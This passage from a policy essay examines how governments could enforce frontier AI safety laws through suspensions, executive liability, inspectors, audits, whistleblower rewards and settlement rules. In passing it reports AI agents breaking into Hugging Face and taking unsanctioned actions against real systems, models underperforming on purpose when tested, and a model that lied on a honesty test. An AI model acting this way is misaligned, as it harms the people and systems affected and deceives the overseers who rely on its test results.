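Congress is considering something similar. A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The Schatz–Warner bill would require developers to share new models with the government before release, as Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026) explains. Anthropic has proposed its own bill, which would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. A single agency could build expertise and avoid conflicting orders, but a developer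 would then have to win over only that agency to keep its model on the market.

A suspension could easily be too expensive to treat as a cost of business. If one model brings in half of the $50 billion developer's sales, each day of suspension would cost about $68 million. Fifteen days would cost about as much as the $1.04 billion fine, and a month about as much as the $2.1 billion one. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's older models and larger if they left for good.

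A suspension of the same length would be more dangerous for a small developer, which may have only one product and could run out of money before fixing the problem. If the law required permits for every model, thousands of harmless companies would also have to wait for approval.

The best argument against suspending a frontier model is that customers would suffer too. Hospitals and businesses may rely on it, and millions of people would lose a tool they use every day because of a test the developer skipped. A suspension also wouldn't stop people from running an openly released model they had already downloaded.

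### Threats that nobody believes

The more a sanction would hurt bystanders, the less likely an authority is to use it, and the company knows this. The expected penalty therefore has a third part. If *p* is the chance that the authority catches and proves the violation, *q* the chance that it then goes through with the sanction and *S* what the sanction costs the company, the expected penalty is

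*pqS*.

Suppose an authority could ban all of the developer's models for a year, at a cost of $50 billion in sales. If *p* is 20% and the developer sees only a 1% chance (*q*) that the authority would impose the ban, the expected penalty is $100 million, less than half of the $208 million gain. A 30-day suspension of the main model would cost only about $2.1 billion, but if the developer sees a 60% chance that the authority would impose it, the expected penalty is about $247 million. That exceeds the gain, so the suspension deters the violation even though the harsher ban doesn't. Boeing had good reason to think *q* was low, since prosecutors never took the company to trial even with a signed confession.

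A narrow suspension is a more credible threat. The DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways but not from city streets. An AI regulator could likewise stop a developer from running autonomous agents on the open internet, or from testing its models' hacking skills internally, while still allowing it to offer its chatbot.

The criminologist John Braithwaite argues against making punishment as severe as possible. Braithwaite (2022) wants authorities to aim for "minimally sufficient deterrence" and to fund detection, warnings and persuasion as well as prosecutions. The formula partly supports him, because raising *S* can make the authority more reluctant to act, while raising *p* doesn't.

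### Government contracts

A government can also stop buying from a developer. If public contracts bring in 1% of the developer's $50 billion annual revenue, a three-year exclusion would cost it $1.5 billion in sales. If the chance of exclusion is 20%, the expected penalty is $300 million, enough to deter the violation. Exclusion probably wouldn't threaten the company's survival, since Markoff found that convictions seldom destroy public companies.

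Excluding a developer from public contracts would also hurt the authority that imposes the penalty. An agency that has built its work around the developer's models will ask for an exception, and the more useful the models are, the stronger its case. A government could also use the threat of exclusion against a company it dislikes for reasons unrelated to safety. Most small developers have no public contracts to lose, so exclusion wouldn't affect them, but a small developer that sells mainly to the government could close.

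### Executives

The threat of prison could deter executives even when their company can easily afford fines. Coffee warns that executives are hard to convict when many people share in decisions, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Legislators can make conviction easier. Under food and drug law, the Supreme Court has twice let stand the convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees, in the *Dotterweich* case of 1943 and the *Park* case of 1975. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, explains that such officers can be convicted even if they didn't take part in the violation or know of it, though they have a defence if they were powerless to prevent it. Congress could write a similar rule for AI. But imprisoning people for something they didn't know about is hard to justify, so judges might impose token sentences.

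Coffee proposes a milder sanction for the whole senior team. While a convicted company was on probation, the court would let it pay senior managers only a modest amount in shares. Managers who had no part in the crime would lose money too, so they would have a reason to watch their colleagues.

He points to the drug company Valeant. Its chief executive received no extra shares if shareholders' three-year return was below 15%, and more than 1.2 million if it was 45% or higher. Valeant raised the prices of some drugs by as much as 600%. A bonus for releasing an AI model first would create a similar incentive.

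Critics told Coffee that the sanction would make good executives leave. He replied that much of an executive's value is tied to one company. His reply is less convincing in AI, where rival labs compete for the same people. The sanction would also barely affect a founder who already owned billions of dollars in shares.

Personal liability would probably reach small developers first, because prosecutors can connect a skipped test to a founder more easily than to a large company's executives.

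### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer who studies liability for AI, would hold the company itself responsible for what its systems do. Companies normally become criminally liable through the acts and intentions of their staff. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no employee had decided to do it, and an AI agent can't legally have a guilty mind. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing.

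Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include use inside the company. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe bases this on a British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

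The offence would move the burden of proof to the company, which has most of the evidence. That could make a sanction against a frontier developer considerably more likely. It would not change the size of the fine, but Slabe notes that a conviction could support orders to withdraw a model or reform the company under supervision.

He rejects strict criminal liability, which would convict a company no matter how careful it had been. He argues that convicting careful and careless labs alike would weaken the message of a conviction and could discourage useful work. He would accept strict liability for simpler breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline.

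His proposal has the same weakness as SB 53's definition of an incident, because nothing is a crime until the harm passes the threshold. A developer that skipped a test but didn't cause that much harm would have committed no offence. Nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution for a frontier model, so a court might rely on whatever the leading labs already do. Slabe thinks a responsible lab would have little to worry about, which is too optimistic while that standard remains so vague.

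Like credit for compliance programmes, the defence would favour large companies, because a careful ten-person developer might have taken every sensible precaution and written down almost none of them. If legislators limited the offence to large organisations, as Britain did, they would spare that developer but also any small developer whose model was dangerous.

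## How can an enforcer detect and pursue violations by a company richer than itself?

An enforcer with little money can still deter a rich company if the enforcer is likely to discover violations. The fine needed to deter a violation falls by two-thirds when the chance of a sanction rises from 20% to 60%. The frontier AI laws in California and New York do little to raise that chance, because they leave most of the evidence with the developers and assign very few officials to check it.

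### Inspectors inside the company

Bank regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to large banks instead of waiting for the banks to report problems. These examiners can read internal documents and question staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants.

Harris (2025), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*, describes regulating virtual currency in New York, where she ran the Department of Financial Services. She built a team of more than 60 specialists and credits it with keeping the crypto companies FTX, Voyager and Celsius out of the state. All three collapsed in 2022, which is fairly good evidence that a specialist regulator can recognise a dangerous company early. But Harris was presenting her department's record to the legislators who set its budget, and her staff could both inspect companies and refuse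 them permission to operate.

Inspection achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. Examiners identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023 but didn't make the bank fix them in time. Public bodies that test AI models are in a worse position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Almost none of the evaluation bodies it identified had the power to act on their findings, and only 22% of the provisions it catalogued were in binding law.

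Government testers have found problems with AI agents. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An inspector stationed at a developer could look for similar events in the company's own test records.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't provide for such inspectors. It lets a new state office collect documents and write further reporting rules, but gives the office no right to enter a developer's premises or test a model. The European Commission can itself evaluate a model, the closest AI law comes to a bank examination.

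Permanent inspection would be cheap relative to the companies' revenue. Five inspectors at each of six frontier developers, at $300,000 a year each, would cost $9 million. If the developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1.5 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every sixteen minutes. Recruiting the inspectors would be harder than paying for them, and people who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems as its managers do. Mehta also points out that some models perform worse on purpose when they recognise a test. An inspector who sees only test results could miss a danger that the company has missed too.

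### Charging the developers for supervision

Stigler warned that companies can lobby to cut the budget of an agency that troubles them. A regulator that can charge the companies it supervises is less exposed to this. Harris says that fees on banks, insurers and other regulated firms pay for her whole department, which receives nothing from the state's general budget.

New York has applied the same method to AI. Large frontier developers must share the full cost of administering the RAISE Act, and may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share. The office can hold its own hearing and penalise a company that doesn't file, without having to sue. But the penalty is only $1,000 a day. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could go a year without filing and owe $365,000, about four minutes' revenue, on top of its unpaid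 share.

The Act calls for "pro rata" shares without specifying what they should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and covers four developers with $50 billion in revenue each and one with $600 million. If all five pay equally, the smallest pays $2 million, or 0.33% of its revenue, while each of the others pays 0.004%. Paying in proportion to revenue is fairer, because the smallest then pays about $30,000 and everyone pays about 0.005%.

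Fees don't guarantee an adequate budget. Harris says the department was "underfunded, understaffed" and had backlogs lasting years when she arrived in 2021. An AI office that relied on fees from five companies would also lose much of its income if one of them left the state or argued successfully that the law didn't cover it.

California partly relies on penalties instead. Money from Unfair Competition Law cases, such as the one against OpenAI, goes into a fund that pays for more consumer protection work. The state borrowed $280 million from this fund over two years, and the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) projects that the fund's balance will fall from $216 million to $1.9 million. An enforcer funded by penalties also has a reason to prefer cases that bring in money, so it could pass over a dangerous violation that hasn't hurt anyone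 yet.

### Who writes the standard for an audit

In a financial audit, an outside firm checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, sets those rules under the SEC's supervision. Audits still fail, as Arthur Andersen's did at Enron, partly because the company chooses and pays its auditor. Outside assessments also failed to make Facebook keep its privacy promises.

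Another weakness of AI audits is that, under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers write the frameworks that auditors would check, as Gallagher explains for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably conclude that Anthropic had followed it, and the public would learn very little.

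Specific promises are much easier to audit than vague ones. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. An auditor could have settled whether the limit applied before the release. But if auditors enforce clear promises strictly, developers have a reason to make vague ones, so audits need minimum standards written by someone other than the developers.

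Auditors also need access. Mehta proposes counting each hour of testing according to how independent the testers are and how much they can see:

weighted hours = hours × independence × access.

His illustrative scale weights access at 1 for testers who can examine a model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. A fully independent team that spends 1,000 hours sending questions gets 200 weighted hours. If the developer's own testers have full access and an independence score of 0.3, their 1,000 hours count as 300. The exact weights are guesses, but the comparison shows that hiring an outside auditor is not enough.

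California is moving towards independent audits. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered officials in September 2026 to speed up a system for auditing the safety of AI models. The state could reduce auditors' conflict of interest by assigning them itself and paying them from a fund that developers finance, so that a developer could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

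### Rewards for insiders

Employees can reveal violations that inspectors and auditors have missed. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Its awards in fiscal 2025 averaged $1.25 million. These awards are good evidence that insiders bring the agency useful information, though some might have done so without a reward.

Large companies are more exposed to whistleblowers. If 50 people know about a skipped test and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. At a small company where three people know, the chance is 6%. In reality, colleagues influence each other, and an employee who thinks the decision was a reasonable judgement call won't report it.

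The SEC's formula would work badly with American AI laws because their fines are low. The table applies the formula to the maximum fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, ignoring the SEC's $1 million minimum.

| Law | Maximum fine | 10% reward | 30% reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
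| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $450 million |

A researcher who owns several million dollars of company shares would be unlikely to risk a career for $100,000. A fixed reward of, say, $2 million for information that proves a serious violation would be better, and fees on large developers could pay for it. The main danger is that people would report weak cases or wait for a small problem to become serious enough to earn the reward. The state could reduce that risk by paying only for evidence it didn't already have and cutting the reward if the employee delayed.

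No frontier law in California or New York offers whistleblowers a reward. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, has promoted an online portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The portal makes reporting easier but doesn't help employees who lose their jobs for reporting.

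### Letting others enforce the law

Legislators can also let private people enforce a statute when the authorities don't. Under the US Clean Water Act, a citizen affected by pollution can sue the polluter after giving the government 60 days' notice. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with book authors shows how much pressure private claimants can apply when a statute gives them clear rights.

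SB 53 leaves its fines to the Attorney General, so The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law but couldn't ask a court to decide, and had to hope that the Attorney General would act. The RAISE Act includes an explicit provision that it creates no private right to sue.

The usual objection to private suits is that lawyers bring weak cases to extract settlements, which would hurt small developers most. If defending a suit costs $300,000, a small company may pay $100,000 to end a claim it would have won, while a frontier developer can afford to fight. A statute could avoid most of this harm by allowing private suits only against large frontier developers, giving the attorney general time to take over the case, and limiting claimants to a court order and their legal costs. Lawyers would then have less reason to bring weak cases, but fewer would take strong ones too.

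### Ten officials in California

In the 2026–27 budget, California's governor proposed giving the state's Department of Justice $2.2 million and eight permanent positions to enforce SB 53. The staff would also review whistleblower complaints and report on them to legislators, according to the California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026). The Department expected to need $250,000 for outside technical experts. That would buy 250 to 500 hours at the $500 to $1,000 an hour it expected to pay experts in social media cases.

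The governor requested another two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services to receive incident reports. The California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved both requests. Together they come to ten positions and $2.8 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much money every half hour.

In the same budget, the Department asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling. It expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people could handle three to five cases at once, though a case against a frontier developer would probably need more people than one against a gambling site.

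The comparison understates what California can do, because the Department has more than 6,000 positions and can move lawyers to an important case. It spent $20.4 million in one year on disputes with the federal government. But it can't easily borrow knowledge of frontier models from other teams. A bill to build a full AI programme in the Department would have cost an estimated $7 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis. CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025) records that the bill stalled in committee in August 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta later said he was "beefing up" the office's expertise through an AI oversight programme anyway, according to DZRH's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

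New York is starting later. Its new office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, less than four months before enforcement was due to begin: Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. In November James created a separate unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. StateScoop reports that the unit will also handle chatbot safety, AI-generated intimate images and other matters, so it will have to divide its time between frontier developers and cases with visible victims.

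The European Commission's AI Office is much larger, with more than 125 staff in 2025, though many work on promoting AI or on other parts of the law. Each leading developer employs thousands of people. An enforcer needs fewer because it only has to investigate a few of the company's decisions, but it needs enough experts to know which documents to ask for and to notice when an answer is incomplete. Harris's 60 specialists in virtual currency are a more realistic target than California's ten.

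### When experts join the companies

Frontier developers and their regulators recruit from the same small group of people. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, lists eighteen writers and advisers and discloses where they have moved since. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser who had proposed both entity-based rules and private certification, is now at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports under the law.

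These moves are not evidence that anyone's work was biased, and the disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. But they illustrate why it is a problem when staff move between regulators and developers, even if everyone behaves well. A regulator who might want a job at a developer has a reason to avoid making enemies there. A developer that hires former officials learns how the agency chooses its cases, and the agency loses people it has spent years training.

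US law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the regulator. A similar rule for AI would be sensible, but a long ban could deter good candidates from joining the government. California's request is roughly $244,000 per position, excluding outside experts, and must cover benefits and office costs as well as pay. Frontier developers pay some researchers several times as much. An agency could offer higher salaries in return for a longer ban, and keep officials off cases involving a company they have worked for or applied to.

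### Several enforcers and one national rule

A company that wins over one regulator gains much less if others can still act. If three authorities decide independently and each has a 50% chance of ignoring a violation, the chance that all three ignore it is 12.5%. Real authorities aren't fully independent, since they read the same news and may rely on the same evidence from the developer, but elected officials in different states answer to different voters.

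States sometimes step in when the federal government retreats. Eichelberger (2026) reports that California's Department of Justice asked for $4.1 million to hire sixteen people for antitrust cases because federal enforcement had fallen. In AI, the Federal Trade Commission withdrew its order against Rytr while state attorneys general were preparing to sue OpenAI.

The Trump administration wants to limit the states' role. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court if they conflict with his policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stops them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, its recommendations included no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent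 checks. If Congress adopted only these recommendations, the states could no longer enforce SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no federal law would replace them.

There is a good case for one national rule. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Suppose a small chatbot company with $2 million in annual revenue has to spend $20,000 a year on legal advice in each of twenty states. The total, $400,000, would be a fifth of its revenue but trivial for a frontier developer. Many states also lack the means to supervise AI companies. StateScoop reports that 75% of state technology officials named insufficient staffing as a major challenge in a November 2026 survey, which was mostly about the governments' own use of AI.

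This argument applies mainly to state laws on chatbots and other products. It is weaker for the frontier laws, which mostly exempt small developers and closely resemble each other. A national law could also pay for more expertise. One draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about 35 times California's request. But Mehta notes that the Center has no mandate to enforce incident reporting, so the money would pay for technical knowledge without providing an enforcer to use it.

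Congress could set one rule and still allow several enforcers. Companies would then have one set of duties to learn, and a change of administration in Washington wouldn't end enforcement. Congress did this for children's online privacy, where state attorneys general can sue under the federal law. The RAISE Act takes a similar approach to incident reporting. New York's office can let developers report under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own, but a developer that then breaks the federal standard also violates New York law.

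States could also share information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states with few experts, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

### Rules for settlements

Most cases against large companies will probably end in settlements, so the rules for settlements matter as much as the maximum fines. Five rules would address the problems that the HSBC and Boeing cases exposed.

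A judge should have to approve a settlement's terms. In England and Wales, a deferred prosecution agreement takes effect only if a judge finds it fair, reasonable, proportionate and in the interests of justice. American judges have much less power, and using it can backfire, as it did when a judge rejected Boeing's guilty plea. A judge who can reject a settlement therefore also needs the power to refuse a dismissal that would defeat the purpose of rejecting it.

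The authority should publish the agreement and, as Root Martinez proposes, a short report by the monitor. It should send the monitor's full report to other regulators, who could then notice if the authority ignored it.

A company that settles should admit the facts. Otherwise the next authority has to prove them again, and the public can't tell whether the company did anything wrong. Companies will resist because injured people could use an admission in their own lawsuits. Their resistance would make some settlements harder to reach, and an authority with ten staff can't take every case to trial. A reasonable compromise would be to require admissions only for serious violations.

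A company that settles should not get another lenient deal for the same kind of violation within, say, five years. The limit should cover only similar violations, because even a well-run large company will break some law every few years. If a developer settles over a skipped safety test and then skips another, the authority should have to seek a judgment in court.

The settlement should also specify in advance what happens if the company breaches it. Suppose a developer promises to let outside evaluators test each new model. The settlement could bar it from releasing a model until they have finished, and set a daily penalty for releasing one early. The authority then wouldn't have to decide whether to punish the company, a decision on which Boeing's prosecutors backed down. An independent person, such as a court-appointed expert, should decide whether a breach has occurred, because the authority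 could otherwise avoid imposing the consequences by declining to find one.

### Counting violations by company size

Enforcement statistics don't include the total number of violations, but random inspections would provide an estimate. Suppose a country has 1,000 small developers and five frontier developers, and its regulator brings twenty actions against small developers and one against a frontier developer. If the regulator inspects 100 small developers at random and finds eight violations, there are probably about 80 in total, and it has acted on a quarter of them. If it inspects all five frontier developers and finds ten violations, it has acted on a tenth of them.

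An estimate from 100 companies is rough, and small developers could plausibly have committed anywhere from 35 to 150 violations. Even at 150, the regulator would have acted on 13% of them, a slightly higher share than for the frontier developers. Inspectors will still miss some violations, and they may miss more at the companies with the most complicated systems.

The regulator should publish these figures along with the number of complaints, investigations and cases closed without action in each size group, the penalties as a share of revenue, and the time each case took. New York's office must publish an annual report from 2028, but the RAISE Act requires it to cover only incidents, developments and recommended changes to the law. The office could add enforcement figures by company size without new legislation. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which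 company a number referred to. This is a reason to delay publishing details of open investigations, but not to withhold the totals.

### Lighter duties and free help for small developers

Small developers need rules they can follow without a compliance department. Harris says her department adjusted its cybersecurity rules for businesses of different types and sizes, trained thousands of institutions and created free tools. An AI regulator could similarly publish a safety framework template that a ten-person company could adapt in a day, answer questions for free, and give companies time to fix honest mistakes before fining them.

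The duties should increase gradually. Ball warns that a fixed threshold for frontier models will eventually cover smaller companies that can't afford to comply, because models that were once at the frontier become cheaper to build. Mehta would instead tie the requirements to a model's capabilities and reach, with the heaviest burden on the few labs whose failure would affect the whole sector. A gradual increase would also reduce the jump in costs for companies that outgrow an exemption.

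A cheap screening test could find the rare small developer with a dangerous model. Suppose 1,000 small developers each have to run a $5,000 test, and the ten whose models show dangerous capabilities then need a $500,000 audit. The total cost is $10 million, compared with $500 million for auditing everyone. The regulator could pay for the screening with fees from large developers, so a harmless small company would need little more than the time to run the test. The test would have to be hard to cheat, and the regulator would need to update it as models changed.
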